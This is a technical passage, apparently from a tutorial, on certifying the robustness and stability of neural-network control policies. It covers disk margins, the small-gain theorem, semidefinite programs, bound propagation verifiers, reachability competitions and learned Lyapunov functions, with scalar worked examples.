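With q = n = 60, both k and h are 10, and an actuator just 1% stronger than modelled destabilises the loop. Larger values of q and n, which correspond to a lower weight on control effort and higher assumed noise, reduce the margin further. Doyle observed that control engineers had often treated both changes as ways to make a design less sensitive. He also noted that such examples are easy to build with plants that are stable on their own, and concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design.

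### Combined changes and the disk margin

Testing the gain and phase margins separately can also miss instability caused by small simultaneous changes in both. Seiler and colleagues give a seventh-order loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and gain margins of 0.2 and 2.1, which meets the customary requirement. At about 2.3 radians per second, L(jω) passes very close to -1 without crossing the unit circle or the negative real axis, where the phase and gain margins are measured. Evaluating their formula at that frequency shows that a 10% increase in gain combined with 5 degrees of extra lag makes the loop unstable.

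Loops like this were rare when engineers designed controllers using graphs, because those controllers had too few adjustable parts to produce them. Seiler and colleagues warn that automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to combined changes. This warning applies to neural networks, which are a very rich class of controllers.

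The disk margin allows for both kinds of change at once. Let f be any complex number of the form

f = (1 + ½(1 - σ)r) / (1 - ½(1 + σ)r), with |r| < α.

Here r is a complex number, α sets the size of the disk of permitted factors f, and the skew σ can allow larger increases than decreases in gain, or the reverse. For a given skew, the disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in the set.

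Take α = 2/3 and σ = 0. The extreme real values of r, which are ±2/3, give

f = (1 + 1/3)/(1 - 1/3) = 2 and f = (1 - 1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 0.5,

so the gain may halve or double. For a pure phase shift φ, geometry gives cos φ = (1 + 0.5 × 2)/(0.5 + 2) = 0.8, and φ is 36.9 degrees. The disk does not contain every pairing of these extremes. A loop whose gain has already doubled has no phase allowance left.

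Computing the margin takes one formula. Let S = 1/(1 + L), the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance at each frequency. For zero skew,

α_max = 1 / (largest value of |S(jω) - ½| over all ω).

For the loop with the 25 in its numerator, the largest value is 2.18, at 1.94 radians per second, so α_max is 0.46. This guarantees stability for gains between 0.63 and 1.59 and for phase shifts up to 25.8 degrees. The same calculation gives the f on the edge of the disk that destabilises the loop, 1.128 - 0.483j, which is 23% more gain with 23 degrees of lag. Without the lag, the gain would have to rise by 260% to destabilise the loop. The scalar loop has a larger disk margin of 1.03, which covers gains from 0.32 to 3.14 and phase shifts up to 55 degrees, almost the same as its classical margins.

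The worst factor also has a practical use. Seiler and colleagues show how to build a stable filter that equals it at the critical frequency and stays within the disk at all others. An engineer can insert that filter into a detailed nonlinear simulation and watch how the loop fails. Plotting the margin against frequency also shows where the loop is weak, for instance near a structural resonance, and whether the model is accurate there. (Feedback that improves the margin at one frequency may reduce it at another.)

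### The small-gain theorem

The disk margin formula is a variation on the small-gain theorem, which applies to nonlinear and time-varying errors too. Split the loop into a known part M and an unknown block Δ, each stable on its own, and connect them so that each one's output is the other's input. Let m and γ be their L2 gains, the largest factors by which each can enlarge the size of a signal, where size is the square root of total energy. The theorem is that the loop is stable if

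m × γ < 1.

To see why, let a be the signal entering Δ, c the signal leaving it, and e an outside signal of finite energy. Up to any time T, the size of c is at most γ times the size of a. The size of a is at most m times the size of c, plus the size of e. Substituting the first bound into the second gives

size of a ≤ (size of e) / (1 - mγ).

The bound does not depend on T, so the signals can't grow without limit. The signal shrinks on each pass around the loop, and the contributions from all the passes add up to a finite total. The only property of Δ that the proof uses is its gain.

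Suppose the scalar loop has hidden motor dynamics that distort the command by up to 30%, as in the previous section, so γ = 0.3. A distortion δ enters the state equation x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + δ(t), and the command is -0.7x. A constant δ of 1 holds the state at 2 and the command at -1.4, and no other signal is amplified more, so m = 1.4. The product γm is 0.42, which is below 1, so the loop is stable for any motor dynamics within the 30% bound. The theorem guarantees stability for distortions below 1/1.4, or 71%. This limit is tight, because a constant loss of 71% reduces b to 0.29, where the loop stops being stable. If the error is known to be a constant increase in b, the limit is conservative. The theorem guarantees stability only up to b = 1.71, although the loop is stable up to 3.14, because a bound on gain alone also allows a loss of strength of the same size.

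### Several errors at once

The small-gain theorem becomes very conservative when there are several separate errors, because it treats them as a single block in which any input may affect any output. Suppose there are two errors, r₁ and r₂, and at some frequency the known part of the system multiplies the output of r₂ by 9 to produce the input to r₁, and multiplies the output of r₁ by 0.01 to produce the input to r₂. The known part has a gain of 9, so the theorem permits errors up to 1/9, or about 0.11. But if each error acts only on its own channel, the loop reaches the edge of instability only when 0.09 r₁r₂ = 1, which requires at least one error to be about 3.3 or more, 30 times the theorem's limit.

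Doyle's structured singular value, written μ, corrects this. At each frequency, it considers only matrices Δ with the errors on the diagonal, finds the smallest one for which

det(I - MΔ) = 0,

and takes the reciprocal of its size. In the example, μ is 0.3. The multi-loop disk margin, which allows independent changes at several places in the loop, is 1 divided by the largest μ over all frequencies.

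For the spinning satellite from the previous section, Seiler and colleagues calculated a disk margin of 2 when one input varies and 0.0997 when both do. When the two outputs vary as well, the margin is 0.0498, which permits gain changes of about 5%. They also analysed a controller for an aircraft's pitch and vertical acceleration. With variation at the control input alone, the margin was 0.774, which permits gains from 0.44 to 2.26. Adding independent errors in the vertical force and the pitching moment reduced the margin to 0.428 and the permitted gains to between 0.65 and 1.54.

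According to Seiler and colleagues, μ is difficult to compute exactly, but efficient algorithms bound it from above and below. Part of the difficulty is that the search for the smallest destabilising Δ is not convex, so an algorithm can find one destabilising error without establishing whether a smaller one exists. An upper bound on μ certifies that the loop is stable for all errors below a certain size, while a lower bound comes with a specific error that destabilises it. If the two bounds are far apart, it remains unknown whether errors of intermediate size can destabilise the loop.

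A standard way to get the upper bound is to change the units of the signals. In the example, measuring the second channel in units 30 times smaller turns both 9 and 0.01 into 0.3, and the small-gain theorem then gives the exact answer. With more channels, a computer searches for the best scaling.

### From quadratic constraints to a semidefinite program

Integral quadratic constraints, which Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer developed into a general framework in 1997, apply the same approach to nonlinearities. The previous section used such constraints to describe uncertain components. To prove stability, one looks for a Lyapunov function V and a non-negative multiplier λ for each constraint, such that

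(change in V) + λ × (the constrained expression)

is negative for every state and every output of the unknown block, except when both are zero. Since the constrained expression is never negative for the real block, V must fall.

The scalar loop with 30% distortion needs one constraint, (0.3u)² - δ² ≥ 0. With u = -0.7x, the left side is 0.0441x² - δ². Take V = x² and λ = 2. The change in V is (0.5x + δ)² - x², and adding twice the constrained expression gives

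-0.66x² + xδ - δ² = -(δ - 0.5x)² - 0.41x².

This is negative whenever x is not zero, so V falls by at least 0.41x² at each step. If the constraint holds only for the accumulated sum, V may rise for a while, but the total of x² over all steps is still at most 1/0.41 times the starting value of V, so the state goes to zero.

With many states, V becomes xᵀXx for an unknown matrix X, and the condition is that a matrix that depends linearly on X and the multipliers is negative definite. Finding such X and multipliers is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard numerical methods solve efficiently. In the scalar case, the program can certify distortions of up to 71%, the same limit as the small-gain theorem gives. With several blocks, the multipliers serve the same purpose as the scaling in the upper bound on μ.

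The method is conservative because the proof covers every block that satisfies the constraints, including many that do not resemble the real one. Adding constraints shrinks the set of blocks the proof covers.

### Applying the constraints to neural policies

A neural network consists of linear layers and activation functions, the simple nonlinear curves applied to each neuron. For the common activation tanh, the output s always lies between zero and the input a, so

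s(a - s) ≥ 0.

This is a sector bound. The analysis groups the network's linear layers with the plant's equations and its activations with the unknown blocks, and the semidefinite program has one multiplier per neuron. Junnarkar and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by He Yin, Peter Seiler and Murat Arcak among those that used this kind of analysis to verify stability and compute certified regions for loops with neural policies.

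A policy with one neuron, u = -0.7 tanh(x), shows why the region matters. The sector bound that holds for all inputs also allows a neuron whose output is always zero. Such a neuron would leave the plant uncontrolled, and the uncontrolled plant diverges, so no stability proof can succeed with that bound. But for x between -3 and 3, the magnitude of tanh(x) is at least 0.33 times that of x. If the state starts in this range, each step multiplies it by a factor between 0.5 and 0.97, so it goes to zero. The true region of attraction extends to about ±3.5.

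Analyses that use every weight of the network become intractable as the network grows, and their results no longer apply once the weights change. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, therefore certified the whole set of policies whose partial derivatives stay within given bounds. Their semidefinite program computes a limit on the loop's L2 gain from these bounds, and training can continue as long as the policy's derivatives stay within them. The linear part of the plant must be stable, either on its own or with a simple controller running beneath the policy.

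In the scalar loop, knowing the sign of a learned correction's slope, as well as a bound on its size, allows a larger correction. Suppose we add a correction that is zero at the target to the controller u = -0.7x, so that the next state is 0.5x plus the correction. If we know only that the slope's magnitude is at most ℓ, the correction's Lipschitz constant, then ℓ must be below 0.5 to guarantee stability. If we also know that the slope is never positive, it only has to stay above -1.5, because the correction must cancel the remaining 0.5x before it can push the state past the target.

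Jin and Lavaei found the same effect in two simulated systems. In a formation of aircraft where each policy receives only the distances to neighbouring aircraft, they could certify policies with Lipschitz constants up to 0.8 using that constant alone. Specifying which measurements each aircraft uses raised the limit to 1.2, and adding the signs of the partial derivatives raised it to 2.5. On a standard 39-bus model of the New England power grid, where the policies adjust the generators' mechanical power, the corresponding limits were 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1.

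The last step in each case is less well supported. Jin and Lavaei could enforce an overall Lipschitz constant by rescaling the network's layers, but they took the signs of the derivatives from the training runs. The theorem requires the bounds to hold for all inputs, but monitoring a run checks them only at the states it visits.

The learned policies lowered the underlying controllers' cost from 58.3 to 41.0 for the aircraft and from 50.8 to 23.9 for the grid. A grid policy trained without the limit did slightly better at first, but its performance began to fall after about 500 iterations. It eventually lost all its gains and disrupted the system as its Lipschitz constant kept growing.

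Junnarkar and colleagues made the disk margin a condition of training. Their method alternates between a reinforcement-learning step that improves the reward and a semidefinite program that checks whether the new network still has the required margin. If the check fails, further programs move the weights to a nearby network that passes. Their constraints let the error in the disk be nonlinear or change over time, so the claim is stronger than a classical disk margin and harder to prove.

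Their test plant was a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod, with a sensor that measures only the position of the rod's tip. The policy was a recurrent network, which has a memory, with two internal states and 16 activations. They required α = 0.353 with zero skew, which guarantees a gain margin of 3 dB and a phase margin of 20 degrees. Over three training runs for each policy, the average rewards, out of a possible 4,000, were:

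- about 1,500 for a linear policy with the guaranteed margin
- about 2,250 for the recurrent network with the same margin
- about 3,000 for two neural networks with no guarantee

The guarantee reduced the reward by about a quarter, though the network still did much better than the linear policy with the same guarantee. However, Junnarkar and colleagues calculated the margin for a simpler model in which the rod is rigid. The margin applies to the flexible rod only if the effect of the bending stays within the disk, and the calculation omits the simulation's 20-newton limit on the force. A margin of 3 dB and 20 degrees is well below the customary 6 dB and 45 degrees.

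### Policies that are robust by construction

A designer can restrict a network's actions instead of checking the network after training. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) did this in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* by adding a final layer to the network. They first used a semidefinite program to find a linear policy and a Lyapunov function V that proves it robust. At each state, the actions that make V fall fast enough under the worst permitted disturbance form a convex set. The final layer replaces the network's proposed action with the nearest one in that set, which is never empty because it contains the linear policy's action.

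In the scalar loop, suppose b lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the state has to shrink by at least 10% at each step. At x = 1, the next state is 1.2 + bu, which must lie between -0.9 and 0.9 for every b. With the weakest actuator (b = 0.5), u must be at most -0.6, and with the strongest (b = 1.5), it must be at least -1.4. The layer therefore changes a network output of -0.2 to -0.6 and leaves an output of -1 unchanged.

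The correction is differentiable almost everywhere, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the network through it. The guarantee also holds during training. Donti and colleagues tested the method on five simulated plants, first under ordinary conditions and then under disturbances chosen to do the most damage within the stated limits. The table gives the average loss over 50 runs (lower is better) for a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO), the robust linear policy, and PPO with the correcting layer.

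| Plant | PPO: ordinary / worst | Robust linear: ordinary / worst | PPO with layer: ordinary / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, disturbance limit independent of the action | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Synthetic, disturbance limit dependent on the action | 82 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 7.2 / 172.1 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 7.7 / 137.6 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
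| Small power grid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

Policies with the layer never became unstable, and under ordinary conditions they outperformed the robust linear policy on every plant. Under the worst disturbances, however, their loss on the small power grid was nine times that of the robust linear policy, because the layer guarantees that V falls but does not limit the loss. Policies trained against an adversary, without any proof of stability, became unstable on both synthetic plants.

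The layer requires the full state and the limits on the disturbance. For the cart and the quadrotor, those limits came from linearising the dynamics, so they held only near the target, and Donti and colleagues had to choose starting states from which V would keep the trajectory in that region. The layer also allows only actions that suit one particular V, so it might rule out a good action that the network proposes.

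Youla-type policies need no such correction at each step. The idea, which takes its name from the control theorist Dante Youla, is to feed the network only what the model failed to predict. In the scalar loop, the prediction error is

e(t+1) = x(t+1) - (1.2x(t) + u(t)),

and the policy is u = -0.7x plus the network's response to e. If the model is exact, e contains only outside disturbances. The network's actions can't influence its own input, so no feedback passes through it, and any network that is stable by itself leaves the loop stable.

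If b differs from the model's value of 1, e(t+1) also contains (b - 1)u(t), so the network's output feeds back into its input. For any constant b between 0.8 and 1.2, the path from the network's output back to its input has a gain of at most 0.32, so by the small-gain theorem the loop is stable if the network's gain is below 3. Recurrent equilibrium networks are useful here because their equations can enforce a chosen gain limit for all values of the trainable weights.

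Ruigang Wang, Ian Manchester and two coworkers published a method of this type in 2023 for partially observed linear plants. Other researchers instead imposed a matrix inequality on the network and the plant together. According to Junnarkar and colleagues, one such method from 2022 covered plants with sector-bounded uncertainty, and others from 2022 and 2024 covered uncertain blocks described by integral quadratic constraints. The disk-margin training on the cart and rod builds on the 2024 method.

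## Bounding a neural policy over a set of states

Most current certificates for neural policies use a more direct calculation than the semidefinite programs of the previous section. The calculation starts with a box of states and a range for each disturbance and uncertain parameter, then computes bounds on everything the closed loop can do in one step. If the bounds satisfy the claim, the claim holds at every point in the box.

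Li and colleagues combine the policy, the plant and the property into a single function F, so the task is always to show that F(x) > 0 for every x in the box. For example, the next state of the scalar loop stays below 1 if F(x) = 1 - (1.2x - 0.7x) is positive. The program stores F as a computation graph, which lists elementary operations, such as additions, products and activation functions, and the inputs to each.

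### Intervals lose the sign of the feedback

Interval arithmetic, the crude method from the first section, bounds each term separately. For 1.2x - 0.7x with x between -1 and 1, it adds [-1.2, 1.2] and [-0.7, 0.7] to get [-1.9, 1.9]. Keeping the symbol x until the end gives 0.5x, which lies in [-0.5, 0.5].

The difference compounds when each step's range becomes the next step's input. After five steps, the interval bound is 1.9^5, or about 25, while the symbolic bound is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. Interval arithmetic therefore can't certify this loop, even though the state halves at every step. It gives the same bound for the policy u = +0.7x, which pushes the state away from the target and multiplies it by 1.9 at every step. The calculation treats the action as independent of the state, so it loses the sign of the feedback, and stability depends on that sign.

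### Replacing neurons with straight lines

Keeping the symbol is easy in a linear loop, but neural policies contain activation functions. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative input into zero. Two ReLU neurons are enough to write the scalar policy as a network:

u = 0.7 ReLU(-x) - 0.7 ReLU(x)

If a neuron's input z is certain to be positive, ReLU(z) is just z, and if z is certain to be negative, it is 0. If z can range from some p below zero to some q above it, Li and colleagues enclose the neuron between two lines:

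αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ q(z - p)/(q - p)

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, so for z between -1 and 1 it is 0.5z + 0.5. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α between 0 and 1.

The next state is 1.2x + 0.7 ReLU(-x) - 0.7 ReLU(x). To get an upper limit, we use the upper line for the neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line for the neuron with a negative one:

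1.2x + 0.7(0.5 - 0.5x) - 0.7αx = (0.85 - 0.7α)x + 0.35

With α = 0, the largest value over the box is 1.2, which doesn't show that the state stays in the box. With α = 1, the largest value is 0.5, which is exact. Every α gives a correct bound, so the program can search for the α that gives the tightest one. In alpha-beta-CROWN, a stage named alpha-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, according to the developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

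Other operations have similar bounds. A sine, such as the gravity term of a pendulum, lies between suitable chords and tangents, and a product of two uncertain quantities lies between planes. The actuator strength b can therefore be another dimension of the box. For x between 0 and 1 and b between 0.5 and 1.5, the planes give 1.5u ≤ bu ≤ 0.5u, because u is never positive. The next state then lies between 0.15x and 0.85x, which matches the hand calculation in the first section.

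### Working backwards through the network

In a network with several layers, alpha-beta-CROWN starts from the output and works back to the state:

1. Write F in terms of the neurons in the last layer. This expression is exact.
2. Replace each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient.
3. Substitute the linear layer that feeds those neurons, and collect the terms.
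4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the state remains, which gives F(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the box.
5. Find the smallest value of a·x + c by setting each state variable to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive, and to the upper end if it is negative.

If that smallest value is above zero, the program has proved the claim. Step 3 preserves the cancellation that interval arithmetic loses, because it adds up the terms that reach the same variable by different routes before bounding them.

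The lines in step 2 depend on the range of each neuron's input. The program can find that range by running the same procedure on the part of the graph that leads to the neuron. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation in one backward pass to that of a gradient calculation in training, which is small enough to repeat many thousands of times.

The verifier accepts only boxes, but many useful sets have other shapes. Li and colleagues rewrite a claim about such a set as "either x is outside the set or the condition holds", which the verifier can check over a box that contains the set. For plants in continuous time, where a proof may need the gradient of a function, they add the gradient computation to the graph and bound it in the same way.

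### Splitting the box

The lines are loosest when many neurons have inputs that can take either sign within the box. Branch and bound, the splitting procedure from the first section, tightens them by cutting the box into pieces. For the two-neuron policy, one cut at x = 0 is enough. On [0, 1], the neuron with input x outputs x and the other outputs zero, so the bound is exact for any α.

Cutting doesn't scale well with the number of states. Dividing the range of each of 12 states into four gives 4^12 boxes, about 17 million, so the program tries to cut where it will help most. One rule multiplies the length of each side by the size of its coefficient in a·x + c and cuts the side with the largest product. Li and colleagues usually prefer this rule to cutting the longest side, although it doesn't always do better.

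Alternatively, the program can split on a neuron, treating the case where its input is positive separately from the case where it is negative. This works better than cutting the box when the input has many dimensions, as an image does, but 30 undecided neurons can produce up to a billion combinations. In 2025 the developers added a technique that discards parts of a piece that can't contain a violation. They say it more than halved the total running time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions.

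### Reachable sets over many steps

A reachable set contains every state the loop can occupy at a given time. Computing it exactly is intractable for most neural policies and nonlinear plants, so Li and colleagues enclose the possible next states in a box, use that box as the new starting set and repeat.

The enclosure can grow without limit even if every box is as small as possible. For example, the scalar loop with one step of delay, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) - 0.7x(t-1), oscillates and settles. If the last two states lie between -1 and 1, the next can be as large as 1.9. The bound for the step after that is 1.2 × 1.9 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.98, and after five steps the bound is 13, while the true maximum is 0.91. The pairs of states that the loop can reach form a slanted parallelogram, and the box around it includes corners that no trajectory visits. The next bound is then computed from those corners too.

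One remedy is to treat all five steps as a single graph, so that terms from different steps can cancel. This gives the exact answer for a linear loop. But with a neural policy, the graph contains five copies of the network, and the errors from all the straight lines accumulate. Another remedy is to use a shape that fits better than a box. A zonotope is the image of a box under a linear map, so it can slant with the true set. A Taylor model keeps track of how the current state depends on the starting state by writing the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval for the error.

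Even an exact reachable set covers only the time steps included in the computation. With a weak actuator (b = 0.2), the scalar loop multiplies the state by 1.06 at each step. If the state starts between -0.1 and 0.1, it stays between -1 and 1 for 39 steps. A tool could correctly prove this 39-step bound even though the loop is unstable and the state can leave the range at step 40.

### Removing the horizon with an invariant set

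An invariant set removes this limit on time. For the scalar loop, one calculation with the symbolic bound shows that every state in [-1, 1] moves to a state in [-0.5, 0.5], so [-1, 1] is invariant. In the delayed loop, a pair of states that starts in the square from -1 to 1 may leave it at first, but after five steps the two latest states are at most 0.91 and 0.49 in size, so the pair lies inside a square with sides 0.91 times as long. Because the loop is linear, the same shrinkage repeats every five steps, and the state converges to zero.

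In 2019 work on persistent disturbances, Wang and colleagues built an invariant set from limits on the measurement, the action, and the input and output of the uncertain block. They chose the limits so that no signal can be the first to exceed its own. For the plant, they add up the absolute values of its response to a single pulse, which gives the largest effect any bounded input can have over infinite time.

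Earlier methods used only the policy's Lipschitz constant or its gain. Suppose training has left a small ripple in the scalar policy, so that u = -0.7x + 0.1 sin(10x), and a disturbance w of at most 0.1 acts on the plant. If we count the linear part of the policy as part of the plant, the loop is

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.1 sin(10 x(t)) + w(t).

A pulse of 1 decays as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which sums to 2. The ripple and the disturbance together never exceed 0.2 in magnitude, so a state that starts between -0.4 and 0.4 stays there. The Lipschitz method represents the ripple only by its gain, which is 1 near the target. Since 1 × 2 is greater than 1, the small-gain condition fails and the method gives no guarantee.

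Wang and colleagues say they prove that their bound is always tighter than the Lipschitz bound, and they report a result five times better on a cart-pole problem. Their method also accepts policies that have no Lipschitz constant because their output jumps, as it does when the action is rounded to a few levels.

This kind of certificate proves only that the signals stay within limits. In the ripple example, the slope of the next state at zero is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the target is unstable. Even without a disturbance, the state moves away from zero and settles near 0.19 or -0.19. Ruling out this instability requires a Lyapunov function, and the same bounding program can check a proposed one.

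### Choosing a solver

Other kinds of solver can check the same claims. Li and colleagues compare them in their tutorial, and the table adds to that comparison points from the previous section and the branch-and-bound examples above.

| Type of solver | How it works | What it accepts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solver, such as dReal or Z3 | Searches for a violation, and proves the claim by showing that none exists | General nonlinear conditions joined by "and" and "or" | Makes little use of graphics processors and scales poorly |
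| Mixed-integer programming | Gives each undecided ReLU an on/off variable | Fairly shallow networks made of linear pieces | The number of on/off combinations |
| Semidefinite and sum-of-squares programming | Searches for multipliers or polynomials that prove an inequality | Quadratic constraints or polynomial dynamics | The size of the program grows with the neurons and states |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | Encloses each operation between lines and splits the box | Any graph made of operations with known linear bounds | The number of pieces grows with the uncertain dimensions |

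Wang and colleagues point out that exact verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so every known method has running times that grow exponentially on some problems. The methods differ in how often this happens. A semidefinite program can prove stability for all time in one calculation, as the previous section showed, whereas bound propagation has to start from a proposed invariant set or Lyapunov function.

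Li and colleagues develop alpha-beta-CROWN, so their view that other solvers scale poorly needs independent support. VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, provides some. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN came first and solved 2,575 problems in the main track, followed by NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the best tools were converging on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

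A year later, alpha-beta-CROWN won again (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Second place went to Vibecheck, a new verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. The solver types in the table overlap in practice. NeuralSAT combines a satisfiability solver's logic with bounds on the network, and alpha-beta-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

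The 2025 competition also showed how unreliable sampling can be. SobolBox samples the network and refines the extreme points, then may report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. The organisers counted 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox, and 437 when they accepted counterexamples that missed the threshold by up to a millionth. They listed none for alpha-beta-CROWN under either rule. (The two counts differ partly because of rounding errors, which can also affect verifiers.)

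### Results on closed loops

VNN-COMP mostly tests networks on their own. The neural-control category of another competition, ARCH-COMP, tests whole control loops, in which a network controls a plant described by differential equations. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools applied to 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers.

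The table gives computing times in seconds for three of the tools on selected benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes to curved sets. CROWN-Reach combines bounds from the CROWN family with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models.

| Benchmark | States | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
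| Double pendulum, "less robust" policy | 4 | 1 s | no proof | 67 | 825 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | 227, smaller starting set | no proof | no proof |

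The number of state variables alone does not reliably predict how hard a system is to verify. The quadrotor has 12, but six of them start at exactly zero, and CORA needed only half a minute to prove the requirement. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a starting set that was a hundred times narrower in each of the six variables that do not start at zero.

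Docking has only four states and a linear plant, yet no tool has solved it for the full starting set. The requirement is a speed limit that rises with distance from the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's nonlinear form. That may not be the whole explanation, since CORA's reachable set grows very rapidly over the 40 control steps even though simulated trajectories appear stable, much as the boxes did in the delayed loop.

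The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the period covered, and each step can add to the over-approximation. CORA succeeded after shrinking the starting range of each state to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

How a policy is trained can affect verification time more than the choice of tool does. The two navigation policies have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, while the other was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster than the first.

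A result can depend heavily on how the tool models the control loop. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network adjusts its action continuously, whereas in the benchmarks the network acts at intervals and holds each action until the next. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement, but immrax found a violation. These results can both be correct because they describe different loops.

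The 2026 competition reused the benchmarks and hardware of 2025. JuliaReach became several times faster on some problems, but the tools could solve nearly the same problems as in 2025. Proving every requirement would not show that any of these control loops is stable, because the longest requirement covers only 40 seconds.

Two benchmark sets in VNN-COMP come closer to that question because they test conditions on a single step. In cersyve, the verifier checks whether a network defines an invariant set that satisfies the safety constraints, for control tasks with two to six state variables. In LSNC-ReLU, it checks the Lyapunov stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor moving in a plane, with a small network modeling the plant. The networks are tiny by the competition's standards, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters in cersyve and 275 in LSNC-ReLU, compared with 138 million in the largest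 image classifier.

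## Lyapunov and dissipativity certificates for neural controllers

A program that bounds one step of a control loop can prove stability for all time if it is given a Lyapunov function to check. An engineer can calculate one for a linear loop, but no general method exists for a neural policy on a nonlinear plant. Researchers therefore train a candidate function, often together with the policy, and then try to prove that it meets the Lyapunov conditions at every state in a region.

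### What a disturbance does to the claim

In the scalar loop without disturbances, V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the state converges to zero. With a disturbance w, where |w| ≤ 0.1, the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). In the worst case the next state has size 0.5|x| + 0.1, which is smaller than |x| only if |x| is above 0.2. Below 0.2, V can rise; at x = 0, for example, a disturbance of 0.1 raises V from 0 to 0.01.

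A cleverer V would not help, because a steady push of 0.1 really does hold the state at 0.2. The claim has to change from convergence to a point to settling in a set around that point. Li and colleagues give a condition for such sets that a verifier can check one step at a time:

V(next state) ≤ (1 - κ) V(x) + ψ(w)

Here κ lies between 0 and 1, and ψ(w) bounds how much the disturbance can add to V at each step. Suppose ψ(w) never exceeds ν. If V(x) ≤ ρ, the next value of V is at most (1 - κ)ρ + ν, which is at most ρ when ρ ≥ ν/κ. The set where V(x) ≤ ρ is therefore invariant for every such ρ. If V starts above ν/κ, its excess over ν/κ shrinks by at least the fraction κ at each step.

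For the scalar loop, κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = 2w² satisfy the condition. Then ν = 0.02 and ν/κ = 0.04, so the state settles within 0.2, which is the exact bound. With κ = 0.25, the smallest usable ψ is 1.5w², and the same calculation gives a looser bound of 0.245.

An actuator limit puts an upper bound on the size of the invariant sets. If the actuator's output is limited to magnitude 1, the interval from -r to r is invariant for every r between 0.2 and 4.5. Beyond 4.5, the actuator is too weak to overcome the plant's growth and the disturbance. For a disturbance of at most d, the lower bound on r is 2d and the upper bound is 5(1 - d). The two bounds are equal at d = 0.71, and a larger disturbance leaves no invariant interval.

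*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses a related condition for plants in continuous time. V must fall at every state farther than a distance μ from the target, under every permitted disturbance. The state then ends up within a fixed distance of the target, called the ultimate bound, which can be larger than μ because the level sets of V are not always round. For example, if V = x₁² + 4x₂² and μ = 0.2, a state 0.2 from the target along the second axis has V = 0.16. That level set extends to 0.4 along the first axis, so the ultimate bound is 0.4.

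### Learning from counterexamples

The delayed loop x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) - 0.7x(t-1) is stable, but the obvious candidate for V fails. Call the latest state p and the one before it q, and try V = p² + q². At p = 1 and q = -1, V is 2. The next pair is (1.9, 1), where V is 4.61. This counterexample shows that V is too small where p and q have opposite signs. A term in -pq raises it there, and a suitable choice of coefficients is

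V = p² - 1.2pq + 0.7q².

At the counterexample, V now falls from 2.9 to 2.03, a factor of 0.7. Multiplying out shows that V shrinks by exactly this factor from every pair of states, so the loop converges to zero.

Training a neural V automates this kind of correction. The details vary, but the procedure usually runs as follows:

1. Begin with a linear design. The network learns to imitate a linear controller, and V starts as that controller's quadratic Lyapunov function or learns to fit the imitating policy.
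2. Search for states that violate the conditions.
3. Retrain V, and usually the policy, on those states together with fresh random ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds nothing.
5. Run a verifier over the whole region. If it finds a counterexample, return to step 3.
6. Look for the largest level set of V that the verifier can certify.

The first step matters because joint training from random weights often fails to converge, as *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) reports. A randomly initialised policy can make the loop unstable, and then no V can satisfy the conditions.

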